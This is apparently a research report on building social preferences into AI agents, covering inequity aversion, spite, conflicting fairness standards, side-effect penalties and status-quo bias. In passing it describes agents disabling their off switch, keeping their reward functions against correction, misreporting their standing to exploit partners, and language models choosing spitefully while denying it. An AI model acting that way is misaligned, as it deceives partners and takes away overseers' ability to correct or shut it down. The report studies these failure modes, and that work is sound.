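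For this reason Byrnes currently favours an AGI that dislikes being confused and comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. It would advise people on the dangers of superintelligence and leave them to decide what to do. He expects even this plan to fail, though he considers the alternatives worse. Nobody has tested the plan, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he says his theory of human social drives still needs experimental data.

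One reader of the July essay proposed making AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such an AI would also have a reason to flatter people, because flattering advice would be certain to earn the payment, while people might reject honest advice.

Competition between developers would remain a problem even if they got the drives right. Byrnes estimates that an AGI might think 1,000 times faster than a person, fitting 20 years of experience into a week. At that speed, a developer who raised one through thousands of hours of conversation with people would fall behind competitors who skipped that step. He suggests the AGI could learn mostly from videos instead. He also expects competition to favour selfish AGIs over generous ones.

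*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether designers need to copy human drives. It argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the situations where it actually has a chance to go rogue. It concedes that some danger remains, since an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives fail to rule out.

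## Exploitation, envy and unequal roles

In most experiments, inequity-averse agents were trained alongside agents with the same abilities and rewards. Agents that different developers build for different customers will be less alike. An inequity-averse agent may meet one that has no aversion to getting more than others, one that earns less for the same work, or one with a different standard of fairness.

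### An inequity-averse agent among selfish ones

Suppose an agent with both weights at 0.6 plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section against an own-payoff maximiser. If it knows what kind of partner it has, it defects, and its preferences cost it nothing. The danger arises when it cannot tell. An agent with β above 1/3 prefers to cooperate if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability p of at least

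p ≥ (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β)

which is 78 percent here. If 80 percent of a population are agents of this kind and the rest are own-payoff maximisers, the inequity-averse agents cooperate with everyone. They average 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.4, while the selfish agents average 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. If developers copy whichever agents earn more, selfish agents will spread until they make up more than 22 percent of the population. After that, everyone defects.

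A single partner can exploit the same threshold in a repeated game. If the inequity-averse agent judges each round separately, it will keep cooperating with a partner that defects at random in one round out of five. The partner then averages −0.8 per round and the agent −1.4. The agent's dislike of being behind limits the damage. If α, the weight on that dislike, is zero, the threshold falls to 56 percent, so the partner can defect in about 44 percent of rounds and leave the agent with −1.9, hardly better than mutual defection. An agent trained with the status-quo loss could become such a partner, since one such agent learned to defect against a partner that always cooperated.

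Hughes and colleagues describe their agents that disliked being ahead as "quite exploitable", because groups cooperated in Cleanup only when almost every member shared that dislike.

One remedy is to make the preference conditional, so that β applies only to a partner that cooperated in the last round. The agent then behaves much like a tit-for-tat player. Against a constant defector, it gets −3 in one round and defects from then on. A selfish partner that gives enough weight to later rounds does better by cooperating.

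Retaliating against defection works less well outside the repeated two-player game. It gives no protection in a single meeting with a stranger. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free rider also deprives everyone else of apples. The agent must also recognise defection, and an accident can look the same. If one tit-for-tat player mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, the two can go on punishing each other in turn.

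Another approach limits how much an agent risks by helping. *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) summarises work in which agents penalised themselves for failing to help another agent only when helping would have involved very little sacrifice or risk. In a foraging game, these agents learned the best cooperative strategies from less experience than ordinary learners needed. However, the rules for when an agent ought to help were specific to that game.

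### When it pays to harm a rival

Dislike of being behind protects an agent from exploitation, but it also gives the agent a reason to harm others. Suppose an agent in a two-player game is behind and can pay c to cut its rival's payoff by k. It loses c, and the gap shrinks by k − c. As long as the agent does not end up ahead, its utility changes by

−c + α(k − c)

so paying is worthwhile when α exceeds c/(k − c). The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest costs 1 and takes 50, which puts the threshold at 1/49, or about 0.02. The human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is about 23 times that. In a group of five, a fine also leaves the agent one point further behind the three players it did not hit, but the threshold is still only 4/46, or 0.09.

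When the rival's lead is small, a fine puts the agent ahead, so the agent's aversion to being ahead (β) counts against imposing it. With the average human weights, a fine is worthwhile only if the rival leads by about 22 points or more. With α at 5 and β at 0.05, the values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, a lead of one apple is more than enough.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the rival did, so an agent that stripped a patch bare is as good a target as one that happened to find a full patch. In one experiment, chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them. In another, capuchin monkeys behaved more like an agent with a high α, cutting off the partner's food whenever the partner had more, regardless of how it got the food.

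Fines can also reduce inequality by making everyone worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one agent has 60 points and the other has none, and a fine leaves them with 10 and −1. The gap falls from 60 to 11, so the poorer agent prefers the new outcome at any α above 1/49, even though it has lost a point and the pair's total has dropped from 60 to 9. In Hughes and colleagues' button game, the agents that destroyed a neighbour's apples for no gain were levelling down. Fights of this kind may also explain the Harvest groups whose collective return averaged −1,935.

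A designer can make an agent lose more for each unit of harm it does to a rival. If a fine took 1 from the agent and only 3 from the rival, α would have to exceed 0.5, slightly above the human average, before the agent would impose it. Setting α to zero removes the motive to harm, but makes the agent easier to exploit. A third option is to apply α only to rivals that have broken a rule, such as the rule not to eat the last apple in a patch. The designer then has to know the right rule in advance, which inequity aversion was supposed to make unnecessary.

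### From envy to spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The definition covers vengefulness, hostility to particular groups and a general wish to do harm. It is broad enough to include dislike of being behind, although an envious agent stops wanting to harm its rival once the gap has closed.

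Spite makes conflict more attractive. Suppose an agent can accept four coins out of ten, leaving six for its rival, or fight for them. Fighting destroys four coins, and each side has an even chance of getting the remaining six. An agent that maximises only its own payoff accepts, because four coins are better than an average of three. A spiteful agent that subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own scores 4 − 3 = 1 for accepting and an average of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for fighting, so it fights. An inequity-averse agent accepts, whatever weights it puts on inequality, because a fight always ends with a gap of six coins instead of two.

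Macé and colleagues worry that training could produce spite without anyone intending it. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, harming the others is a direct way to win. Spite can also benefit an agent as a commitment, as it did for the firm in the previous section that visibly cared only about its lead. A system that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good.

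Spite may also result when agents apply a habit outside the situations in which they learned it. They might learn to cooperate under the threat of a punishment so harsh that nobody ever triggers it. Since the punishment never happens during training, they never learn to make it milder.

The suggested remedies for these causes are to select agents on their own scores instead of their rank, replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, filter out examples of vengeful human behaviour, and search for situations that provoke spite so that developers can penalise it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises the problem of ranking in tournaments between cooperative strategies, where a prize for the top rank would reward entrants for lowering their rivals' scores.

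Macé and colleagues see two main difficulties with reducing spite in artificial agents. Agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and nobody has a good test for telling justified punishment from spite. Agents known to be less spiteful may also get worse offers from their competitors. Macé and colleagues expect this second effect to be small, since other agents will often know little about an agent's preferences. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm, and they are not confident that developers can do it in a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong.

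There is some evidence of spiteful choices in language models that nobody trained to be envious. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, let eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose how many points they and a peer would get. One menu had four options:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
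| D | −1 | −6 |

An agent that maximises its own payoff picks A, while one that maximises only its lead over the peer picks D and gives up six points. The models could revise their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly chosen. Some maximised their own points, while others gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage. When asked directly, the models mostly denied any such motive.

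The points had no use outside the game, and prompts that repeatedly reported who was ahead may have made the lead seem important. One of the study's three measures counts any points a model gives up on its first choice as a sign of envy, so a careless choice would also raise the score.

### When equal treatment favours defection

An inequity-averse agent treats every gap in payoffs as unfair, including gaps that nobody's behaviour caused. Demir and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner serves five extra years for a previous conviction, whatever either prisoner does.

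| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner is always behind, so that prisoner's β makes no difference. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second gets a utility of −6 − 5α by cooperating and −5 − 2α by defecting. Dislike of being behind therefore raises the gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, which is 2.8 at α = 0.6. The gain is the same if the first prisoner defects.

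The first prisoner always serves less time than the second, and gains 1 − 3β by defecting. With β above 1/3, the first prisoner cooperates even with a defector, because serving one more year narrows the gap from five years to two. The second prisoner therefore exploits the first, even though both dislike inequality. Compared with mutual cooperation, the first serves three years instead of one, and the second serves five instead of six.

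Demir and colleagues propose three changes. The first is to compare how well each agent is doing by its own standards. If e_i is an agent's running sum of rewards, and e_i^min and e_i^max are the lowest and highest values it has had so far, the comparison uses

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

Rescaling the prisoners' payoffs in the same way gives each of them 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The five extra years no longer affect the comparison, so the second prisoner no longer has a reason to defect to catch up.

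The second change multiplies each agent's α and β by a number φ (phi), so that agents whose actions affect others more have a stronger social motive. With the third change, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent learns the rescaled sums of the agents it can see and requests their latest information about the rest.

The researchers tested the changes in four unequal games, with ten training runs each. In one version of the Coin Game, one agent earned 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5, with the losses from stolen coins scaled to match. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. In the other two games, the rewards were equal but the abilities differed. Some Harvest agents had a wider time-out beam, and one Coin Game agent, by taking its partner's coin, made only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

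Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat in the Coin Game with unequal rewards, but the agent with larger rewards in particular did not fully cooperate. With the three changes, both agents learned to take only their own coins, and learned it faster.

In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents fell behind and incurred such heavy penalties that they stopped moving, leaving the high-reward agents to eat the remaining apples. Under a related method, which penalised agents for departing from equal rewards in either direction, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low-reward agents were targeting them. The three changes got the low-reward agents harvesting again in the first case and stopped the targeting in the second.

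When agents differed in ability, inequity aversion made Harvest more peaceful overall but widened the gap between agents with wide beams and those with ordinary ones. The modified version of inequity aversion closed that gap. In the Coin Game, the modified agents again learned to cooperate faster.

The experiments do not show which change mattered most, because the modified agents had all three. The researchers chose φ in advance for each type of agent. In the Coin Game, φ raised the weight on being ahead from 0.1 to 0.4 for the low-paid agent and to 1.2 for the high-paid one. But the agent that could control which coins appeared got a multiplier of 8, while its ordinary partner got 13.5. This is hard to reconcile with asking more of agents that have more influence.

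### Who sets the scale

Rescaling replaces one judgement about fairness with another, because whoever chooses the scale decides which inequalities the agents respond to. Ignoring the second prisoner's extra years is reasonable if the earlier conviction was just, but hides an injustice if it was not. In Harvest, a high-paid agent can count as equal to a low-paid one while earning three times as much.

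Using each agent's own past as the scale also makes a long-deprived agent seem well off, because an agent that has never had more than one point looks fully satisfied with one.

An agent could also manipulate its score by exaggerating its range. Suppose two agents each have a running sum of 5 and have ranged between 0 and 10, so both score 0.5. If one claims to have once reached 20, its score drops to 0.25, and a partner that dislikes being ahead has a reason to give way. The agent could do the same without lying by taking a large amount once, early on, which would raise its maximum. Demir and colleagues' method relies on agents to report their own positions and pass on what they know about others, and none of the agents in the experiments misreported.

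If the rules of the game are known, a designer could instead calculate the ranges from them. Agents could also estimate one another's rewards from behaviour, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents do, but those estimates fail when agents value the same things differently, as they do here.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Two agents can both want a fair outcome and still fail to reach one because they have different standards of fairness. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives two examples from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains from an agreement, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same proportion of the most it could gain. An agent that follows one standard may see a proposal based on the other as exploitation, even if both agents know all the payoffs.

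*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with a simple game. Two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. An agent that wants the highest total favours Bach, and one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible favours Stravinsky. Tossing a coin to decide gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the best result by the Nash standard. Each player then gets three quarters of their best possible payoff, so the result would count as equal if payoffs were rescaled as Demir and colleagues do.

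The choice of units matters here too. If the first player's payoffs were measured in units four times as large, Bach would give 1 and 1, and Stravinsky 0.5 and 2. Stravinsky would now have the higher total, and Bach would now be better for the worse-off player, although the game itself had not changed. The coin toss would still be best by the Nash standard.

For a harder test, Stastny and colleagues changed the Coin Game so that two agents had to step on some coins together to collect them, and one agent gained more than the other from these coins. Each agent could also take certain other coins alone. The agents earned the highest combined reward by always collecting together, but an inequity-averse agent would sometimes let the one that gained less take a coin alone.

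The researchers trained the agents separately and then paired them. Each agent followed a cooperative policy based on its own standard and punished a partner that departed from it, an approach adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich. In the table, 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. "Either" means the agent could switch between standards.

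| Standard of the agent in the first role | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards did very badly in one assignment of roles (0.12) and well in the other (0.92). This is probably because an inequity-averse agent in the less fortunate role takes coins for itself, and its partner punishes this as defection. The researchers confirm that their agents sometimes mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating. When the inequity-averse agent has the better role, it tolerates its partner's extra coins, so there is nothing to punish.

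Agents that could switch standards began by checking whether their partner was following the other standard. If so, they picked a standard again at random. They punished only behaviour that fitted neither standard. Letting the first agent switch raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91, and letting the second agent switch raised it to 0.69.

A flexible agent can be exploited, because it ends up following the standard of any rigid agent it is paired with. This gives a developer a reason to build a rigid agent and hope that others build flexible ones. If both developers do this with different standards, cooperation fails. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, when each player insists on the outcome it prefers, the first can get no more than 2 and the second no more than 1, and they may well get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove that any policy that exceeds such limits against rigid opponents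 must be exploitable.

Their agents also knew each other's rewards and had only two standards to choose from. Real negotiators can misstate what they want, and an agent that switches standards whenever someone claims to hold a different one would be easy to deceive.

### Changing orientation during use

Agents can also change the weight they give to others' outcomes depending on how well they are doing. Collins describes a method called Svoie, first published in 2023, in which each agent has a fixed social value orientation that a simulated emotion sometimes overrides. The agents played Colored Trails, a repeated negotiation game, with randomly chosen opponents. After poor results, an agent was more likely to act spitefully, trying to maximise its lead over its opponent. After good results, it was more likely to adopt a passive, inequity-averse strategy.

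Populations of these agents had significantly less inequality of welfare than populations with fixed orientations, whatever mix of orientations they started with. Lower inequality alone does not show an improvement, since spiteful losers can reduce it by making winners worse off. A designer would also need to know what happened to total welfare and to the worst-off agents.

Svoie agents respond to how well they have done, whereas Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents respond to what their partner does. When opponents are random, a Svoie agent that has just been exploited may retaliate against a stranger. Because success makes the agent passive, a patient opponent in a longer relationship could let it win a few small rounds and then exploit it in a large one.

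## Resistance to change and inconsistent choices

Status-quo bias and loss aversion make an agent compare outcomes with a reference state, such as the current state or its starting state. Such an agent may block changes that people want, keep a group in a bad arrangement, or choose differently depending on where it started.

The closest experiments on resistance to change come from research on side effects, the damage an agent does while completing a task. Researchers penalise agents for departing from a reference state, which is the main component of status-quo bias, though they aren't trying to copy a human bias.

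### Penalising an agent for changing things

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. No designer can list everything the robot should leave intact, so researchers add a general penalty for changing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

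r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline state that the agent compares with s. The measure d is how much the two states differ, and β is the penalty's weight.

Their own measure, relative reachability, captures how many options the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it cannot to 1 if it is already there. With S as the set of all states,

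d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a broader measure called attainable utility. They give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise an action a by

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where Q_i is the best score the agent could get on goal i after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not retrieve it.

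The penalty relies on the present state being worth keeping. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defends this as a rough approximation, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Bostrom and Ord would accept this kind of reason for keeping things as they are, but it doesn't hold where the surroundings are bad. In Cleanup, for example, cleaning the polluted river changes how well an agent could do on any goal involving apples, so the attainable-utility penalty would discourage cleaning it.

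### The person at the conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way.

Suppose the restaurant has 20 possible states, and the dish is intact in 10 of them. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach those 10, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 10/20 = 0.5. If the agent instead takes the dish off the belt and can put it back later, it can still reach nearly every state, so the penalty is close to zero. The agent therefore takes the person's meal, although it has no use for the food.

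This result occurred with both relative reachability and attainable utility. An agent penalized with a cruder measure, based only on whether it could return to the starting state, did not interfere with the meal. The moving belt made a return impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats in that state too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. However, this baseline may lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, a vase moved along a belt towards a drop, and the agent earned 50 points for lifting it off. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every remaining step. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put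 the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the state after each action with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

Comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects, such as the breaking of a vase dropped from a tall building, which is still intact a moment later. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing.

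Turner and colleagues ran variants of their method on five small tests. All the variants below avoided trapping the crate and bumping into a person, but they differed on the other three tests.

| Baseline and measure | Lets a pallet reach a person | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Allows its own shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
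| Stepwise inaction, counting only lost ability | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows why the attainable-utility penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that shuts down, so a penalty for losses alone does not discourage it from disabling the switch.

### What the stepwise baseline gets wrong

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which stepwise inaction fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the damage. After that, the default is that the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

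They therefore went back to running the baseline from the start of the episode, and added a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the sushi restaurant, this agent interfered with the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. They also proved that in environments without chance events, this reward gives an agent no incentive to depart from the baseline except to complete its task.

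But a baseline that starts from the beginning again allows the agent to undo useful work. Lindner and colleagues point out that closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect, and that the existing baselines either discourage both or permit both. Krakovna and colleagues' answer was to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

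Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting at any moment, it will crash, so almost anything it does looks harmless by comparison. In a chaotic environment, where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, the agent may either do nothing or act under a penalty too weak to prevent harm. The penalty would also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so while doing something else.

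*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws a distinction that helps explain the last problem. The baseline in this research is used to measure how much an agent has changed, not to set a standard for how well things should go. An agent penalized for such change may avoid a large improvement as it would a large loss, whereas a loss-averse agent at least welcomes gains.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative changes, the choice that led Turner and colleagues' agents to disable the off switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to set the weight of the penalty, which is a separate problem from choosing the baseline. It adjusts the weight during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This addresses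 Lindner and colleagues' concern that a designer who lowers the weight in steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

### Locked into defection

In a social dilemma, attachment to the last outcome can preserve either cooperation or defection. Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section gets a bonus of k points whenever it repeats its last move. It looks one round ahead and expects its partner to repeat their last move too.

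| Agent's last move, partner's last move | Reward for repeating | Reward for switching | Agent repeats if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | −1 + k | 0 | k is above 1 |
| Cooperated, defected | −3 + k | −2 | k is above 1 |
| Defected, cooperated | k | −1 | always |
| Defected, defected | −2 + k | −3 | always |

The bonus must exceed 1 to keep two cooperators from defecting. At that strength, all four outcomes are stable, including the two in which one player exploits the other. If both players choose their first moves at random, a quarter of pairs keep cooperating, a quarter keep defecting, and in half one player keeps exploiting the other. The average payoff, excluding the bonus, is −1.5 per round. This is better than the −2 that own-payoff maximisers get, but only because the bias preserves whatever cooperation the random first moves produced. If the designer adds the bonus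 after the agents have learned to defect, every pair stays at −2.

The bias also keeps the players from agreeing to stop defecting. Switching together to cooperation would raise each player's payoff from −2 to −1, but continuing to defect is worth −2 + k, so they refuse when k is above 1. If the players look further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.96, a lasting gain of one point per round is worth 25 points. Both thresholds rise together from 1 to 25, provided the partner would keep cooperating whatever the agent did.

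In Stag Hunt, the bonus has no such benefit. Two cooperators already have no reason to switch, and with a bonus above 3, two defectors would refuse to switch to cooperation together, even though each would gain 3 points.

The status-quo loss of Badjatiya and colleagues avoids some of this, since it favours repeating a move only after a better reward than expected.

### Refusing a swap in both directions

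Loss aversion can make an agent's choices depend on what it already has. Suppose an agent values an apple and a pear at one point each, counts gains and losses separately for each fruit, and gives losses a weight of 2. If it has four apples, swapping them for four pears counts as a loss of 8 and a gain of 4, so it refuses. If it starts with the pears, it refuses to swap them for the apples. An agent that added up the total value before comparing would count no loss in either swap.

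Whoever chooses the agent's starting goods can therefore determine what it ends up with. A supplier who wants to get rid of apples can give the agent four first. The agent will then refuse to trade them even for seven pears, because it values the trade at 7 − 8 = −1, although it would have chosen the pears if it had started with nothing.

The supplier can do more if it can change the reference point without changing what the agent has. Suppose the agent has four apples, and the supplier persuades it that four pears are already set aside for it. Keeping the apples now counts as gaining four apples and losing four pears, which is worth 4 − 8 = −4. Paying a coin, also worth one point, to get the pears counts as a loss of 2 after the loss weight, so the agent pays. The supplier then says that four apples are set aside, and the agent pays another coin to swap back, which leaves it with the same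 four apples and two fewer coins.

An agent that can lose money indefinitely in this way is vulnerable to a money pump. A designer can protect the agent by tying its reference point to what it actually has, because a supplier cannot change that just by talking.

### Does a biased agent have to lose money?

The usual money pump exploits circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with, but less money. Some researchers use such cases to argue that a capable agent will come to maximise a single utility function, because any other way of choosing wastes resources.

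An agent that only refuses to swap four apples for four pears, or the reverse, does not trade in a circle. John Wentworth made this point about pizza toppings in *Why Subagents?* (2019). An agent that keeps pepperoni when it has pepperoni, and mushroom when it has mushroom, has no utility function over toppings, but nobody can exploit it by offering swaps. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it neither prefers one topping to the other nor regards them as equally good.

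Wentworth compares such an agent to a committee that changes something only if every member agrees. This rule prevents a sure loss. In the fruit example, one member might value apples at 2 points and pears at 1, while the other values pears at 2 and apples at 1. Both approve giving up apples for pears only if the agent gets more than two pears for each apple, which is what a loss weight of 2 requires. Every swap the agent accepts leaves it better off by both members' scores, so no series of swaps can leave it with only part of the fruit it started with. The proof assumes that the reference point is always what the agent has now.

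*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar rule, proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, in which a person leaves the default only for something they prefer to it. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stay with the status quo.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes avoiding losses from taking every available gain, and treats the second as a stronger requirement. The agent with four apples would accept a fifth. But if the only way to get five apples is to swap its four for four pears and then swap the pears for five apples, it refuses the first swap and keeps its four apples.

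Wentworth later withdrew his original claim for this reason. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) imagines two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one refuses to move from mushroom to anchovy and the other refuses to move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Both would do better if each sometimes gave up a veto. Suppose they would otherwise end up with mushroom 40 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 30 percent. By giving up their vetoes with the right probabilities, they could reduce mushroom to 30 percent and raise pepperoni to 40 percent, leaving anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that an agent with preferences like these has a reason to bind or modify itself to fill the gaps in them.

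Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist shutdown, disagreed in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He argued that an agent that foresees both swaps can take the first without acquiring a fixed preference between mushroom and anchovy. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the better pizza, but it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth replied that an agent might look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answered that such an agent could choose by treating the first swap as a gamble on the later offer.

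An agent that accepts swaps between options it cannot rank needs another safeguard. Otherwise it might trade four apples for four pears and then the pears for three apples. Under Thornley's rule, it refuses the three apples because it previously had four. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the four apples are no longer on offer by then, so the agent has no reason to let them affect its choice. An agent biased towards the status quo avoids this dispute by refusing the first swap, but it misses some gains.

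These arguments do not settle whether advanced agents will lose their status-quo bias. As Thornley says in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), money-pump arguments are not theorems about how agents must behave, and their conclusions depend on assumptions that may be false.

### Would a capable agent keep its bias?

An agent that can edit its own code could remove a bias, but whether it would have an incentive to depends largely on where in the agent the bias is located. Suppose an agent has ten chances a day to switch to a slightly better option, and each switch is worth half a point.

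If status-quo bias is built into the reward as a penalty of 1 point per switch, the agent does best by never switching. Without the penalty, it would switch ten times a day. Under its current reward, those switches would gain 5 points and lose 10 in penalties, so the agent has an incentive to keep the penalty. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with this kind of incentive to preserve its reward function, though the agent might rewrite the function in an equivalent form.

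If the reward has no penalty for change, and the agent stays put only because of an added rule for choosing actions, deleting the rule would earn the agent 5 more points a day, with no loss by the standard of its own reward. The same reasoning applies to a bias in the training loss. An agent training a successor to earn the same reward would keep the biased term only if it helped the successor do so.

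By the same reasoning, a capable agent would protect inequity aversion in its reward, including a harmful dislike of having less than others. A designer who got the weights wrong might then struggle to correct them. An agent can also have a selfish reason to keep a bias that isn't in its reward, if others can see the bias and make the agent better offers because of it.

Status-quo bias in the form of incomplete preferences may be harder to preserve. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, because without it the agent might later choose y. Thornley concedes that an agent with no preference between x and y has no such reason. If it came to prefer x, it would choose x, and it doesn't currently object to that choice. He has considered training agents to value keeping their current preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

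Training that favours agents that collect the gains a biased agent misses could also remove the bias, without any decision by the agent. Thornley points out that this depends on which opportunities are common. Suppose that in half of cases choosing B leads to an offer of something better than A, and in the other half choosing A leads to an offer of something better than B. An agent that doesn't look ahead misses out half the time whether it always picks A, always picks B or keeps whichever it has, so making its preferences complete would not make it miss out less often.

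All of this assumes that an agent pursues the reward it was trained on. It may have learned something else, such as a habit of repeating moves that happened to score well. It would then protect whatever it had learned to pursue, rather than the formula its designer wrote.

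## Human biases in language-model agents

Language models can acquire human-like biases without a designer writing a formula for them. A model may learn to split money evenly, or to leave things alone, from the human text it is first trained to predict or from later fine-tuning on people's judgements of its answers. Because nobody specified these biases, researchers have to measure them through the model's behaviour, usually by having it play games that economists designed for people.

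### Even splits and their wording

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with downloadable weights to divide a sum of money with another player. In this variant of the dictator game, the other player could refuse the offer, but the model then kept everything, so a model maximising only its own payoff would offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

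The researchers fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers, allowing for random noise in each choice. The table converts some of their estimates to this report's notation, where α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead.

| Player | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.10 | 3.68 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| Phi 4 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.30 | 0.17 |
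| People (Nunnari and Pozzi's averages) | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. They are probably right about the direction of this difference, but the estimated sizes are unreliable because this game cannot separate the weights from the noise. For Phi 4, halving the noise and cutting the weights to 0.66 and 0.99 leaves the predicted probability of every offer unchanged. The offers do show whether β is above 0.5, the point above which a dictator prefers an even split to keeping everything. Eight of the nine models with estimates have a β above 0.5, while the human average is below it.

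Some of the models may have been repeating text from their training data. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 would have received a higher payoff if the offer had been refused.

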